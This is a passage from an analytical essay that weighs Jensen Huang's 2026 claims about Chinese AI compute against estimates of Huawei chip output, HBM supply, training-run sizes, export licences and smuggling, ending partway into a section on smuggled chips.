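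The best evidence came in December, when Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's co-founder and chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Public estimates had usually been too high. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, made the same point on X and added that many of the models took far less, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The total includes post-training, according to a clarification on X cited in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026).

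Mythos Preview could still be an exception to "most", and it may not count as a released model at all, because Anthropic never made it generally available. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, thinks Mythos may well have used more than 10^26 FLOP and that the models below that threshold probably include several versions of Opus. The figure is best treated as a plausible low estimate.

To turn it into chips, rearrange the formula for the size of a training run:

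number of chips = total FLOP ÷ (FLOP per second per chip × share of that speed achieved × seconds)

A chip with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, roughly that of an H100, completes about 3.1 × 10^21 FLOP in 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds) if it sustains 40% of its peak. A 10^26 FLOP run would therefore take about 32,000 of these chips. The table adds two larger runs, in case Mythos was one of the exceptions, and slower chips, because Patel said Huawei's 910C had a third to a half of the H200's performance.

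| Size of the run | Chips at 10^15 FLOP per second | Chips half as fast | Chips a third as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | 32,000 | 64,000 | 96,000 |
| 3 × 10^26 FLOP | 96,000 | 193,000 | 289,000 |
| 10^27 FLOP | 322,000 | 643,000 | 965,000 |

Patel's ratio understated the 910C's raw speed. Tom's Hardware gives the chip a peak of 780 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, nearly four-fifths of the H200's. Huang's claim that "7nm chips are essentially Hopper", the generation that includes the H100 and H200, is therefore a fair rough description of this chip.

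The share of that speed a lab can use matters more. The Shenzhen team that tuned DeepSeek's V4-Pro for Ascend got 34% of peak speed after months of work and 12% with a public recipe. A 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP would take about 48,000 Ascend 910C chips at 34% and about 140,000 at 12%. A cluster that large would probably get a lower percentage than the team's much smaller one, because chips in larger clusters spend more time waiting for each other.

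China has that many chips. SemiAnalysis put Huawei's 2025 output of the 910C chip at 653,000, so 48,000 would be about 7% of one year's supply of that one model.

On paper, China even has a single site that could do the job. Researchers often convert different chips into "H100-equivalents", which ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* calculates by dividing a chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers by the H100's. *Huawei Horinger*, by the research group Epoch AI, uses company disclosures and satellite images to estimate that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia held 81,000 H100-equivalents by August 2026. At 40% of peak speed, the site would finish 10^26 FLOP in just over five weeks. When Patel published the interview in April, though, only one building was running, with 19,000 H100-equivalents, and the same run would have taken five months.

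These sums assume that every chip at the site is free and that all of them can work on one model. Ascend has a poor record on the second point. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train a model called R2 on Ascend chips but couldn't complete a run, even with help from engineers Huawei sent. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. More recently Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, has said that it trained a model with a trillion parameters on a domestic cluster of 50,000 chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines whether that is technically plausible. The cluster is close in size to the 48,000 chips in the sum above. But the amount of computation in Meituan's run can't be worked out from the number of parameters alone, and it may have been far less than 10^26 FLOP.

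Huang was probably right that China had enough chips for one run of this size, and the case for this got stronger during 2026. It's much less clear that a Chinese lab could have done the run on Chinese chips in April.

### What the final run leaves out

The figures of 10^26 FLOP and 32,000 chips cover only the training run that produced the finished model. Before that run, a lab tests hundreds of ideas, most of which fail, on smaller models. It also uses older models to write and check training data, and some large runs go wrong and have to be restarted. Meanwhile, the lab needs computing power to serve the previous model to customers and to develop the next one.

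If a lab completes four runs of 10^26 FLOP a year and these take a fifth of its research compute, it needs 2 × 10^27 FLOP a year for research. That would take about 160,000 H100-class chips running at 40% of their peak, five times the 32,000 in the simple sum, and it excludes the chips needed to serve customers. The one-fifth share is only an example, but four runs a year may be too few. Kaplan's charts include three internal models from August, September and November 2026 that Anthropic had not released, in addition to its released models.

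Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* lists how a lab allocates its compute as one of three things the public should be able to track.

Huang claims that most of AI's progress comes from algorithms. Kaplan writes that algorithmic progress has dominated in recent years, which is closer to Huang's view than to Anthropic's policy paper from May, which credited compute. Algorithmic progress also helps Huang's case because it reduces the compute needed to reach any fixed level of ability. A Chinese lab that lacks the compute to train a Mythos-class model this year may be able to train one next year with the same chips. backslashN draws a similar conclusion and worries that clusters too small for anyone to monitor could soon be enough for dangerous models.

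But Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

### "A ton. Millions."

When Patel asked how many chips Huawei had shipped in its record year, Huang answered, "A ton. Millions. Millions is way more than Anthropic has."

SemiAnalysis counted 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024 and 805,000 in 2025. Epoch AI estimates 800,000 for 2025 and expects about 1.5 million in 2026, a forecast that matches the Wall Street Journal's report of Huawei's plans. So "millions" was wrong for any single year up to the interview, and an exaggeration even for 2024 and 2025 combined, which total 1.3 million.

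Shipments are a partial check on the forecast. AdValorem's *1‑Quarter Shift* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that the market research firm IDC counted 572,000 Huawei AI chips shipped in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier. If shipments grow from the first half to the second by the same proportion as in 2025, the 2026 total will be almost exactly 1.5 million.

The comparison with Anthropic is weak evidence either way, because Huawei's chips go to cloud companies, telephone operators, government projects and many labs. A fair comparison would be with all the chips sold to American customers. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold 4.5 million chips in 2025 and will make 5.9 million in 2026.

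Nvidia's chips are also much faster. Epoch AI converts each company's expected output for 2026 into H100-equivalents and gets 880,000 for Huawei and 23 million for Nvidia. Huawei makes about a quarter as many chips, each with about a seventh of the peak speed, and so produces under 4% as much compute. The top of Epoch AI's range is 6%. Huawei's weaker software probably makes the real gap wider.

China has other chipmakers besides Huawei. IDC's figures for the first half of 2026 include about 444,000 AI chips that are neither GPUs nor Huawei's, nearly all from Alibaba, Baidu and Cambricon. If those were as good as Huawei's, adding them would raise China's output to perhaps 7% of Nvidia's. But that comparison leaves out American chips from Google, Amazon and AMD.

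A teardown of the 910C, Huawei's leading chip in 2025, found processor dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. Chinese companies had stockpiled or smuggled these parts. Huang said an AI chip is something "they can make themselves," but that was only partly true of the chips that gave Huawei its record year.

The next generation shows what happened when Huawei had to rely more on SMIC, the Chinese foundry that makes its processors. The 910C has two processor dies of about 665 square millimetres each. The Ascend 950 has two of about 400. Epoch AI thinks Huawei shrank them because large dies are more likely to contain a defect. A simple model of the share that work is

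share of good dies = e^(−A × D)

where A is the die's area and D is the number of defects per unit of area. With 0.2 defects per square centimetre (an example, not SMIC's actual rate), 26% of the larger dies would work and 45% of the smaller ones. Huawei gets more usable chips this way, but each contains less silicon. The 950 has about half the H100's speed on 8-bit numbers, four years after Nvidia began shipping the H100.

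SemiAnalysis reports that the foundry SMIC has poor yields and gives only a small part of its capacity to Ascend because phone processors are better business. SMIC could change that allocation quickly, but in 2026 processors weren't Huawei's scarcest part.

### "Plenty of HBM2"

Patel asked about memory as well, and Huang said, "They have plenty of logic, and they have plenty of HBM2 memory."

China had a good deal of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), but most of it was foreign and the supply was running out. Epoch AI reports that Chinese companies bought more than 10 million stacks of foreign HBM before the United States restricted sales in December 2024. That was enough for 1 to 2 million Ascend chips, and Epoch AI expects it to run out in 2026. In November, *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reported that no Chinese memory maker yet produced HBM in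 volume, and that Huawei was shipping its own without naming the manufacturer.

Epoch AI's forecast for 2026 shows how Huawei was stretching the supply:

- 750,000 chips are the 950PR, which uses slower memory of a more ordinary kind.
- 430,000 are more of the old 910C, using what remains of the stockpile and HBM that smugglers brought in during 2025.
- 240,000 are the better 950DT, with HBM from two Chinese makers, CXMT and XMC.
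- 80,000 are the 950DT with smuggled HBM.

Only about one chip in six will have Chinese HBM.

To estimate what Huawei could make with Chinese HBM alone, Epoch AI starts with SemiAnalysis's figure for the number of silicon wafers CXMT devotes to HBM each month. It estimates how much usable memory each wafer yields, assumes Huawei gets 75% of that memory in 2026, falling to 65% in 2028, and divides by the memory in each chip to get the number of chips. It allows five months for a wafer to end up in a finished product. On this estimate, Huawei's output in 2026 would be about a two-hundredth of Nvidia's, because Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM and gets 2.7 times as much computing power from each gigabyte.

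SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to go from 5,000 HBM wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 at the end of 2028. By then, Nvidia would have only 11 times as much usable memory as Huawei, but its chips would do 9 times as much with each gigabyte, so Huawei's output would be about 1% of Nvidia's.

These forecasts depend on the plans of companies, including Nvidia, that often miss their targets. They also leave out smuggled parts and the 950PR's ordinary memory. But even at the end of Epoch AI's range most favourable to China, Nvidia stays more than 20 times ahead each year through 2028. Huang can be right about HBM only if Epoch AI's forecasts are wrong by far more than their margins of error.

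Huang's confidence in Chinese manufacturing looks more justified over a longer period. Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could produce 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030 in an optimistic scenario where all of China's memory makers expand. That is more than half of what Nvidia will make in 2026, though Nvidia will also have advanced by 2030.

### A thousand copies or a million

The million AI hackers in Patel's example would need chips for inference, where memory speed often matters more than processor speed. To write each token, a chip has to read the parameters the model is using. DeepSeek's V4-Pro uses 49 billion parameters per token, which take up at least 24.5 gigabytes at four bits each. The 950DT's memory delivers 4,000 gigabytes per second, and that bandwidth can give a single user at most about 163 tokens per second. Nvidia's Rubin, the chip in its Vera Rubin systems, has 22,000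 gigabytes per second and could reach about 900.

Patel said the difference in bandwidth could be almost an order of magnitude, which is about right for the newest chips. Rubin has 5.5 times the bandwidth of the 950DT and nearly 14 times that of the 950PR. Blackwell, Nvidia's previous generation, has only twice the bandwidth of the 950DT.

In the port of DeepSeek's smaller V4-Flash model to older AMD chips, one server handled 64 users at once, at about 21 tokens per second each. If each copy counts as one user, a million copies would need about 15,600 servers, or 125,000 chips at eight to a server. Mythos Preview is presumably much bigger than V4-Flash. If each token took ten times as much computation, a thousand copies would need about 1,250 chips and a million copies about 1.25 million.

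This estimate is very rough, and an agent that spends half its time waiting for other programs would need fewer chips. But it suggests that China could easily run a thousand copies of a Mythos-class model, the lower number in Patel's example, while the higher number, a million, would take most of the chips Huawei makes in 2026.

The government could seize the chips in an emergency, but Chinese companies already had other plans for them. People familiar with DeepSeek's plans told Bloomberg that the company wants at least 160,000 of Huawei's 950DT chips for a data centre in Inner Mongolia, to run its models for users (TechNode, 2026). That is half the 950DTs Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026, and the timing depends on Huawei's ability to produce them.

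Kok, Yew and Ng (2026) report in *Jensen Huang is back* that by late November Tencent and Alibaba were warning of delays and possible cuts to their expansion plans. New American rules limiting Chinese access to chips and to data centres abroad had made matters worse. In December the journalist Jing Yang told a podcast that DeepSeek and Moonshot had money for more compute than they could get, according to Leong (2026) in *Nvidia, Jensen Huang & China Chip Smuggling Explained with Jing Yang*. These companies therefore did not have plenty of compute in the ordinary sense.

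### One tenth, or one hundredth

Patel cited estimates that China had "one tenth the amount of flops that the US has", because of limits on what its factories could produce. Huang said the amount of compute in the United States was "100x more than anywhere else in the world".

Patel had confused the number of chips China makes in a year with the number it has. China has bought a lot of American chips over the years, so its share of the world's stock is larger than its share of new production.

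| What the estimate counts | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Compute by country since 2022 (Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*) | Customs records and Chinese production | US 72%, China about 10% |
| Compute by owner at the end of 2025 (Epoch AI) | Sales of leading AI chips, without smuggled ones | Chinese companies just over 5% |
| Huawei's output in 2026 (Epoch AI) | Supply of each type of memory, then chip speeds | Under 4% of Nvidia's |
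| Huawei's output with Chinese HBM only (Epoch AI) | HBM wafers at Chinese makers | About 0.5% of Nvidia's in 2026, 1% in 2028 |

By the first estimate, the United States has about seven times as much compute as China. By the second, the five largest American cloud companies alone, which held 71% of the world's total, had almost fourteen times as much as all Chinese companies together. Patel's "one tenth" falls between the two. It was too high as an estimate of production, since Huawei makes less than a twenty-fifth of what Nvidia does.

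Older figures are consistent with this. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) cites an earlier Epoch AI estimate that amounts to a fivefold gap, and an estimate from the think tank RAND of a gap of up to tenfold in high-performance clusters. It also gives the total announced at a Chinese industry conference, 788 × 10^18 FLOP per second in June 2025, or about 800,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's work on smuggling implies roughly 2 million by the end of that year. The conference total was six months older and probably missed smuggled and rented chips, which make up almost half of China's compute according to *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026).

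None of these estimates comes near Huang's hundredfold gap in the compute each country has. The closest figure is Epoch AI's forecast that in 2028 Nvidia would make about 100 times as much compute as Huawei could with Chinese memory alone. If correct, that forecast would contradict Huang's claim that China could easily replace American chips.

Some critics of chip sales exaggerate too. The Council on Foreign Relations says even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's production by 2027 wouldn't bring it to half of Nvidia's. But a hundred times Epoch AI's main estimate of Huawei's 2026 production would be almost four times Nvidia's output that year. The claim holds only if one excludes every chip that depends on foreign or substitute memory.

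The gap is also large at individual sites, which matters because a lab trains a model at one site or a few. Huawei's data centre at Horinger has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI expects Horinger to grow from 81,000 H100-equivalents to 141,000 by early 2028.

### Cheap electricity and large clusters

Huang's best technical argument was that China could make up for weaker chips by using its spare electricity to run more of them. "AI is a parallel computing problem, isn't it?" he asked, and suggested connecting four or ten times as many. When Patel raised memory bandwidth, Huang answered, "Huawei is a networking company."

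Huawei has built this kind of machine, the CloudMatrix 384, which joins 384 of its 910C chips into one system. It performs 300 × 10^15 operations per second, about 1.7 times as many as Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a rack with 72 Blackwell chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force*. But it draws 559 kilowatts, compared with 145 for Nvidia's rack, so the Nvidia system performs 2.3 times as many operations per watt. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025) estimate the ratio at 2.6 in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, a SemiAnalysis article.

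Chinese companies can afford the extra electricity that Huawei's chips use. Matching one Nvidia rack takes about 60% of a Huawei CloudMatrix. That share draws 335 kilowatts, 190 more than the Nvidia rack, and the extra power costs about $117,000 a year at 7 cents per kilowatt-hour. The rack's 72 chips cost $2.9 million at $40,000 each, Epoch AI's rough price for the current B300. A Chinese company that can't buy the Nvidia rack is unlikely to give up on AI because of an added yearly electricity cost equal to 4% of the price of those chips.

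The same 60% of a CloudMatrix contains 230 chips, so Huawei uses more than three of its chips to replace each of Nvidia's. On Epoch AI's figures, Huawei would have to make 39 million chips like those in its 2026 mix to equal Nvidia's output for that year, 26 times as many as it will make. At Horinger's rate of about 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, running them would take some 48 gigawatts. China has well over 3,000 gigawatts of generating capacity and could probably supply another 48, but it couldn't get enough high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to make the chips.

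Huang was right that China has enough electricity, but that doesn't solve its shortage of chips. The empty, fully powered data centres he described would be expected in a country that could build power stations and data centres faster than it could get chips to fill them.

His point about networking is better supported. The CloudMatrix's 384 chips together read about 1.2 million gigabytes per second from memory, twice as much as the 72 chips in Nvidia's rack, so connecting many chips overcomes the slow memory on each one. For work limited by memory speed, Epoch AI thinks a 950DT at a guessed price of $20,000 may offer as much bandwidth per dollar as a B300. It considers Huawei most competitive in networking.

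The larger machines are harder to judge. Any chip in the CloudMatrix can exchange data with any other at its full 400 gigabytes per second, a little under half the speed in Nvidia's Blackwell rack. Huawei's next system, due at the end of 2026, connects 8,192 chips, too many for every pair to exchange data at full speed. It has 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a pod and 8 pods in total. Data moving between pods passes through several shared connections, any of which can become congested, so engineers have to arrange the work so that chips mostly exchange data with nearby chips.

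That suits models like DeepSeek's, whose experts are spread across many chips. According to Huawei, 96% of the messages between those chips are two bytes long. For messages this short, response time matters more than bandwidth. Huawei hasn't published measurements showing how well the whole machine communicates under load, so Epoch AI declines to assume that the network makes up for the chips.

### How far behind the models were

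Chinese models were closer to American ones in 2026 than one would expect if China has perhaps a seventh of America's compute. DeepSeek estimated in April that V4-Pro trailed the best models in reasoning by three to six months, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 came close to the leading American models in July. At the end of the year, the best Chinese models were still some months behind.

This is good evidence for Huang's view that clever researchers can do a great deal with limited hardware. But Chinese labs had trained their leading models mainly on American chips and may have copied capabilities from American models, so the small gap doesn't show how well they could do on their own.

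A lag of a few months also means a larger gap in capability than it used to. Epoch AI found that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, rose almost twice as fast over the last two years as over the two before. A lab that stayed six months behind throughout would now trail by nearly twice as many points as before.

Comparisons of public models also miss part of the lead. 凤凰网 points out that the November model in Kaplan's charts was clearly more capable than Fable 5.2, the best model Anthropic had released. In April, Mythos Preview was likewise more capable than any model Anthropic had released. A Chinese lab could have matched every model on sale and still been behind the model Anthropic's staff were using. Kimi K3 had strong general results three months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, but that doesn't establish that it was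 as good as Mythos Preview at finding software flaws.

Revenue is a rough measure of how much people use the companies' models. China's six leading AI companies earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together, according to Epoch AI. Lower prices explain some of that gap, but a company short of chips can't serve many more customers.

Huang later said that AI companies in China are very, very constrained by a lack of compute, and that the shortage is pushing them to design more efficient models. They were still raising money and doing everything they could to make their businesses work. He was talking to the podcaster Lex Fridman, who had visited AI companies there before meeting him in Taipei around the time of the Computex trade show. His remarks are from the Chinese version of their conversation, published in 华尔街见闻's *黄仁勋谈中国 AI 公司*.

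This fits his claim to Patel that China had already passed the necessary threshold only if that threshold is low, such as enough chips to train a single model or run a few thousand copies of it. Chinese companies need far more chips if they want to serve hundreds of millions of people, run their own experiments and keep up with Anthropic.

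## Whether Nvidia's sales would replace Huawei's chips or add to them

Chinese companies wanted more compute in 2026, but buying Nvidia's chips would give them more only if they didn't buy fewer Chinese chips as a result. Patel asked Huang why he thought any compute Nvidia held back "would exactly be replaced by Huawei". Huang answered, "There's evidence right now. Their chip industry's gigantic."

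A gigantic industry can still be unable to fill its orders. The number that would settle the question is the *displacement rate*, the share of the compute in each Nvidia sale that China would otherwise have got from a Chinese supplier. If Nvidia sells an amount of compute S and the displacement rate is d, then

compute added to China = S × (1 − d)

compute that Chinese suppliers no longer sell = S × d

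Suppose Nvidia sells China 100,000 chips. The numbers here are invented, and the table gives Chinese chips as the number of Nvidia chips that would do the same work.

| Displacement rate | Sales lost by Chinese suppliers | Compute added to China |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 100,000 |
| 25% | 25,000 | 75,000 |
| 75% | 75,000 | 25,000 |
| 100% | 100,000 | 0 |

Huang claimed that withholding chips barely slows China and hands Huawei a market. Both claims depend on a high replacement rate, meaning that Nvidia's sales would mostly replace Huawei's. Patel's argument depends on a low rate, because at 100% the sales would give Chinese labs no additional compute. Huang's point about developers depends less on the rate, since a programmer who gets an extra Nvidia chip may write for CUDA even if Huawei still sells everything it makes.

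By Patel's comparison, an H200 does the work of two or three of Huawei's 910Cs, so even if a company bought one H200 in place of one 910C, the displacement rate would be only a third to a half. To reach 100%, the company would have to give up two or three 910Cs for every H200 it bought.

### A queue for every chip

Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*, argues that Nvidia's sales in China would replace almost none of Huawei's chips. Mowshowitz writes a newsletter on AI and discloses in the post that he owns Nvidia shares. He reasons that Nvidia and Huawei can each sell every chip they make, so selling an Nvidia chip in China just moves that chip to China.

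If Alibaba received 10,000 H200s and cancelled an order for 20,000 Ascend chips, Huawei would keep producing at the same rate and sell the 20,000 chips to the next company in the queue. China would end up with all of them plus the H200s. This holds as long as Huawei's output is limited by how many chips it can make, which in 2026 depended mostly on memory, rather than by demand.

High prices suggest that many buyers were waiting for Nvidia's chips. By the end of October, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan (over $800,000) on China's unofficial market, about three times its price a year earlier, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters report. Servers with Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips cost more than 20 million yuan.

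Chinese companies were also rushing to buy the RTX PRO 5500, a weaker Nvidia graphics card that complies with the export rules. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered over 3 million of them, worth more than $35 billion at list price (BNN Bloomberg, *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders*, 2026). Chinese orders totaled more than 6 million cards, while Nvidia expected to make at most 3 million for the whole world in 2027, according to a Chinese summary of Reuters' reporting (杨, *传字节、阿里、腾讯订购超300万张英伟达GPU，总价逾350亿美元*, 2026). Nvidia might fill only 5% to 10% of the orders, according to *Nvidia blames “outdated” curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s* (Stan, 2026).

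The 6 million figure probably exaggerates demand, because companies that expect to get a tenth of what they order have a reason to order more than they need. The server prices are better evidence, because few companies would pay three times last year's price for an H200 server if Huawei had something comparable in stock.

### One fewer for American buyers

Mowshowitz also argues that each chip Nvidia makes for China is one it doesn't make for the United States. He thinks this would make the sales a mistake even if AI were an ordinary technology, because they would help China's economy at the direct expense of America's. The argument no longer applies once Nvidia can meet all the demand for its chips, which Nvidia doesn't expect before 2028.

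The January export rule is meant to deal with this by forbidding sales to China that delay an American order. That condition is hard to meet during a shortage. The H200 is an older chip, but it needs high-bandwidth memory that could go into newer ones. An H200 has 141 gigabytes and Nvidia's B300 has 288, so two H200s use about as much memory as one B300.

Nvidia could in theory avoid some of this conflict by making chips for China on factory lines that its American customers don't need. Near the end of the interview, Patel asked whether Nvidia might return to spare 7nm capacity, though he wasn't asking about China. Huang said nobody could afford the research and development needed to go back. He said he would do it "in a heartbeat" only if the world were never going to have more capacity.

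Nvidia's comments in November support Mowshowitz. New American rules had just threatened its sales to data centres abroad that serve Chinese customers, and the investment bank Jefferies forecast that the rules could cost Nvidia $44 billion to $62 billion in the next year. Kress said the backlog of demand for newer chips would protect total revenue, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). If she is right, Nvidia has other buyers waiting, and staying out of China costs it little for now.

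But the loss to American buyers would be small compared with the gain to Chinese ones. By Epoch AI's estimates, a shipment of 600,000 H200s, about the number that later piled up in Hong Kong, is under 3% of the compute Nvidia will produce in 2026 and about two-thirds of what Huawei will produce. The compute such a sale would add in China is therefore a better reason to worry about it than the shortage in America.

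### What Huawei earns from an empty market

Huang was thinking longer term. He told Patel that conceding the market let Chinese companies "develop scale" and their own ecosystem. Designing a chip and writing its software costs about the same whether a company sells 100,000 chips or a million. Customers also find bugs, and a factory gets better at making a chip as it makes more of them. Each sale Huawei makes because Nvidia is absent helps pay for its next chip.

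This seems to fail if Huawei would sell all its chips anyway, but Nvidia's absence can still raise the price. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that Huawei makes 500,000 chips in either case and charges $20,000 each without Nvidia in the market, but $15,000 with it. Huawei earns $10 billion without Nvidia and $7.5 billion with it. The displacement rate is zero, but keeping Nvidia out still gives Huawei an extra $2.5 billion to invest. Chinese chip factories planned for 2029 are also a safer investment if Nvidia is unlikely to be back by then.

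This matters less if the Chinese government replaces the lost income with subsidies. Mowshowitz adds that selling chips could speed up Chinese chipmaking, because Chinese engineers would use better AI to design chips and manufacturing tools. No one has measured either effect well.

The long-run argument is still much stronger at a high displacement rate. If every five sales that Chinese suppliers lose to the 100,000 Nvidia chips in the table cut their later output by one chip a year, they would make 5,000 fewer chips a year at a rate of 25%. It would take 15 years to cancel out the 75,000 chips that China gained, and the Nvidia chips would be obsolete long before then. At 75%, Chinese suppliers would make 15,000 fewer chips a year, which would cancel out the gain of 25,000 in less than two years.

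The share of Nvidia's sales that replace Huawei chips should rise as Chinese companies make more memory. Once Huawei can build enough chips for its customers, a company that buys from Nvidia would leave a Huawei chip unsold. Nvidia's sales would therefore add the most compute, and do the least damage to Huawei, in the next few years, which Patel called critical.

### From 95% to zero

Huang told investors that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to zero, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* (2026). The figure is Nvidia's own, and a share of zero can't include smuggled chips or chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

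US export licences did little to reverse the fall. In the quarter that ended in October 2025, after licensing had started, Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth of H20s, according to *NVIDIA Corporation Q3 FY2026 Earnings Call*, a summary of that quarter's call. That was less than a thousandth of its revenue. In February 2026 Nvidia told investors that it was assuming no revenue from data centre chips in China in its forecast.

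The US government licensed more buyers after Patel's interview. By May it had approved about ten Chinese companies for the H200, including Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and JD.com. *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) reports that the number of licensed buyers was still growing in July. But Jeffrey Kessler, a senior Commerce Department official, told Congress on July 14 that only a "very small quantity" of the chips had reached mainland China and Hong Kong, according to *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026).

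The main obstacle was now the Chinese government. Its planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, has to approve every purchase of H200s, and for months it approved almost none. In July the Information, a technology publication, reported that officials had told Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and others that they could get permission to buy limited quantities. The H200s were meant for training, and officials wanted companies to prioritize Chinese chips for inference.

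The first real deliveries came in August, when ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 H200s. Regulators wanted the companies to keep most of the American chips they were allowed to buy outside the mainland and pointed them to Hong Kong, which doesn't have enough electricity to run that many. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, judged that the chips had come too late for Nvidia because Chinese products were already taking over the market.

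These figures, from unnamed officials and company sources, show how few of the chips got through:

| Stage | Number of H200s | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| American licences | Up to 100,000 for each of about ten companies | Tom's Hardware, citing the Financial Times |
| Total that Beijing might approve | Fewer than 200,000 | AsiaOne, citing the Information |
| Deliveries to the mainland by early November | About 10,000 for each of several companies | AsiaOne |
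| Chips waiting in Hong Kong in early November | About 600,000 | AsiaOne |

Nvidia eventually earned some money from the licences. It sold $2.4 billion worth of Hopper products to China in the quarter that ended on October 25, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), another Reuters report. That was about 2% of the $115.8 billion in revenue that Nvidia reported for the quarter. Nvidia had probably not yet sold most of the 600,000 chips stockpiled in Hong Kong, because $2.4 billion spread over all of them is only $4,000 each, far below the price of an H200.

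On November 17, Kress told analysts that Nvidia had stopped shipping licensed Hopper products to China and had no plans to resume. She gave no reason. Nvidia's forecast for the quarter ending in January 2027 assumes no Chinese revenue from data centre chips, as secwatch.observer notes. The forecast alone wouldn't prove much, because Nvidia (2026) had assumed the same in August and then sold $2.4 billion worth of these chips to China.

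Beijing's restrictions are one likely reason for the halt, and American politics is another. Harvey Jones, Nvidia's new chair, said that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace", according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026), a Bloomberg report. On the day of Kress's announcement, Nvidia also created a board committee to oversee national security policy and export controls. The day before, the US government had issued its rules on foreign data centres, which, according to Technopolis News, bar advanced American chips from those that serve Chinese customers remotely. Seven months earlier, the government had been licensing more Chinese buyers, and now it was closing off a way for them to use better chips abroad.

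### The sales Beijing would allow

Huang asked for a chance to compete in China, and the H200 licences partly tested what would happen if he got one. Washington had approved the chip and Chinese companies were desperate for it, but Nvidia's best quarter in China brought in $2.4 billion. At that rate, it would have earned $9.6 billion a year, about a fifth of the $50 billion market Huang had described to investors. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Technopolis News that Beijing would rather build demand for its own chips than keep relying on better ones from Nvidia.

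Huang can fairly blame some of Beijing's reluctance on the export controls. China already wanted its own chip industry and set up a national chip fund in 2014, eight years before the United States restricted Nvidia's chips. Yet it let Nvidia dominate the market during those years. Chinese officials had much less reason to accept this after the United States showed that it could cut off the supply. But even if the controls caused the reluctance, lifting them wouldn't necessarily end it.

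In April, Mowshowitz predicted that Beijing would block Nvidia's sales whenever they threatened Huawei's ability to make and sell chips, leaving only sales that the United States should not want. The instructions that the Information reported in July are close to what he predicted. H200s would go to training, where Huawei's chips are weakest, and Chinese chips would keep as much of the inference market as possible. A policy like that holds the displacement rate near zero, because China gets the compute it can't produce and Huawei loses very few customers.

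That is bad for Huang's argument, but it also makes Patel's fear less urgent, because Beijing was keeping out most of the chips that Washington had agreed to sell. A company running 10,000 H200s at 40% of their peak speed would need more than nine months for a training run of 10^26 FLOP. But the 200,000 chips that Beijing was reportedly willing to consider could complete six runs of that size in 90 days if companies pooled them into large enough clusters.

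Beijing could also change its mind. Once the US licenses the sales, the Chinese government decides when the chips come in, and it might want far more of them if Huawei ran out of memory or a Chinese lab came close to a breakthrough. In November, 600,000 H200s were already in Hong Kong. Nvidia's halt makes a sudden surge in imports less likely for now, though Kress didn't say whether the halt was permanent.

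## Whether the controls can be enforced

Nvidia's halt ended its licensed sales to China, but Chinese companies had never depended on those alone. Smugglers were breaking American law by bringing banned chips into the country, and companies in Southeast Asia were buying chips and renting them to Chinese customers over the internet. American law generally allowed such rentals until November 2026. Patel and Huang argued as though Chinese labs could use only the chips that Nvidia sold to China.

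### How much smugglers brought in

Smuggled chips usually pass through a buyer outside China that orders servers as if for its own data centre and then sends them on to China. Grunewald notes that in most of the alleged cases, a little-known company ordered far more chips than it had a clear use for. Chinese law doesn't forbid selling the chips once they arrive, so the sellers can look for customers fairly openly.

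The most thorough count is Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), published two weeks after the interview. It estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents (90% range 290,000 to 1.6 million) into China by the end of 2025, about as much compute as Elon Musk's xAI had at the time.

Epoch AI reached this figure from two directions. It first listed the chips that prosecutors and journalists say went missing outside China, which come to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Some of these allegations may be false, and some of the chips may never have reached China. On the other hand, nobody has noticed all of the smuggling. The basic sum is

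total smuggled = known chips that arrived ÷ share of smuggling that comes to light

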